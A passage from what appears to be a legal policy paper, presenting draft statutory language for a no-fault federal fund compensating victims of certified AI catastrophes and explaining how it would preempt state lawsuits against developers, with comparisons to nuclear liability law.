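> (a) A person who suffers physical injury or financial loss in a certified AI catastrophe, or the family of a person killed in one, may recover from the Fund without proving fault.
>
> (b) As long as the Fund pays these losses in full, no one may recover damages for them from a developer under State common law or any State statute, unless the developer acted recklessly or intentionally.
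>
> (c) A State may still sue for an order to stop a continuing danger.
>
> (d) Subsection (b) takes effect when the Fund holds $[amount] and accepts claims. It does not apply to earlier catastrophes or pending suits.
>
> (e) If subsection (b) ends or the Fund stops paying in full, anyone with an unpaid loss may sue under State law within two years, even if another time limit has passed.
>
> (f) Nothing else in this Act preempts, expressly or by implication, a claim under State common law or a generally applicable State statute. Compliance with this Act is evidence of reasonable care in such a suit, but not a defense.

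The bill would have to define "certified". It could use the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk and let victims ask a federal court to certify a catastrophe if the Secretary refuses. The nuclear scheme shows why victims need that option. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the operator could keep its defenses.

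"Financial loss" would cover the hospitals' canceled procedures as well as their damaged computers. In exchange for their right to sue, victims would be compensated "without proving fault." "In full" means that a developer loses its protection if the fund pays only 25 cents on the dollar. Developers will object that this leaves them with unlimited liability after the worst catastrophes. Congress could respond with a cap like Price-Anderson's, but victims would then bear the losses above it unless the government covered them. "Any State statute" prevents a victim from avoiding the bar by suing under a wrongful-death act. The exception for recklessness still gives developers a reason to be careful.

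Subsection (c) preserves abatement orders because a fund can pay people harmed by poisoned water but cannot prevent another attack. A sponsor who wanted only federal officials to restrict models would delete this subsection. Subsection (d) prevents Congress from ending lawsuits before it has replaced them, and does not affect pending suits. Subsection (e) restores victims' claims if the preemption expires or the money runs out, and sets a new filing deadline because the original one will often have passed.

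Subsection (f) limits the replacement to catastrophes. The three test suits in their original form would continue under ordinary state law because none reaches the threshold. If the agent in Suit A attacked 30 hospitals, the families and hospitals would seek payment from the fund, and the developer would face their damages claims only if it had been reckless or the fund had failed to pay.
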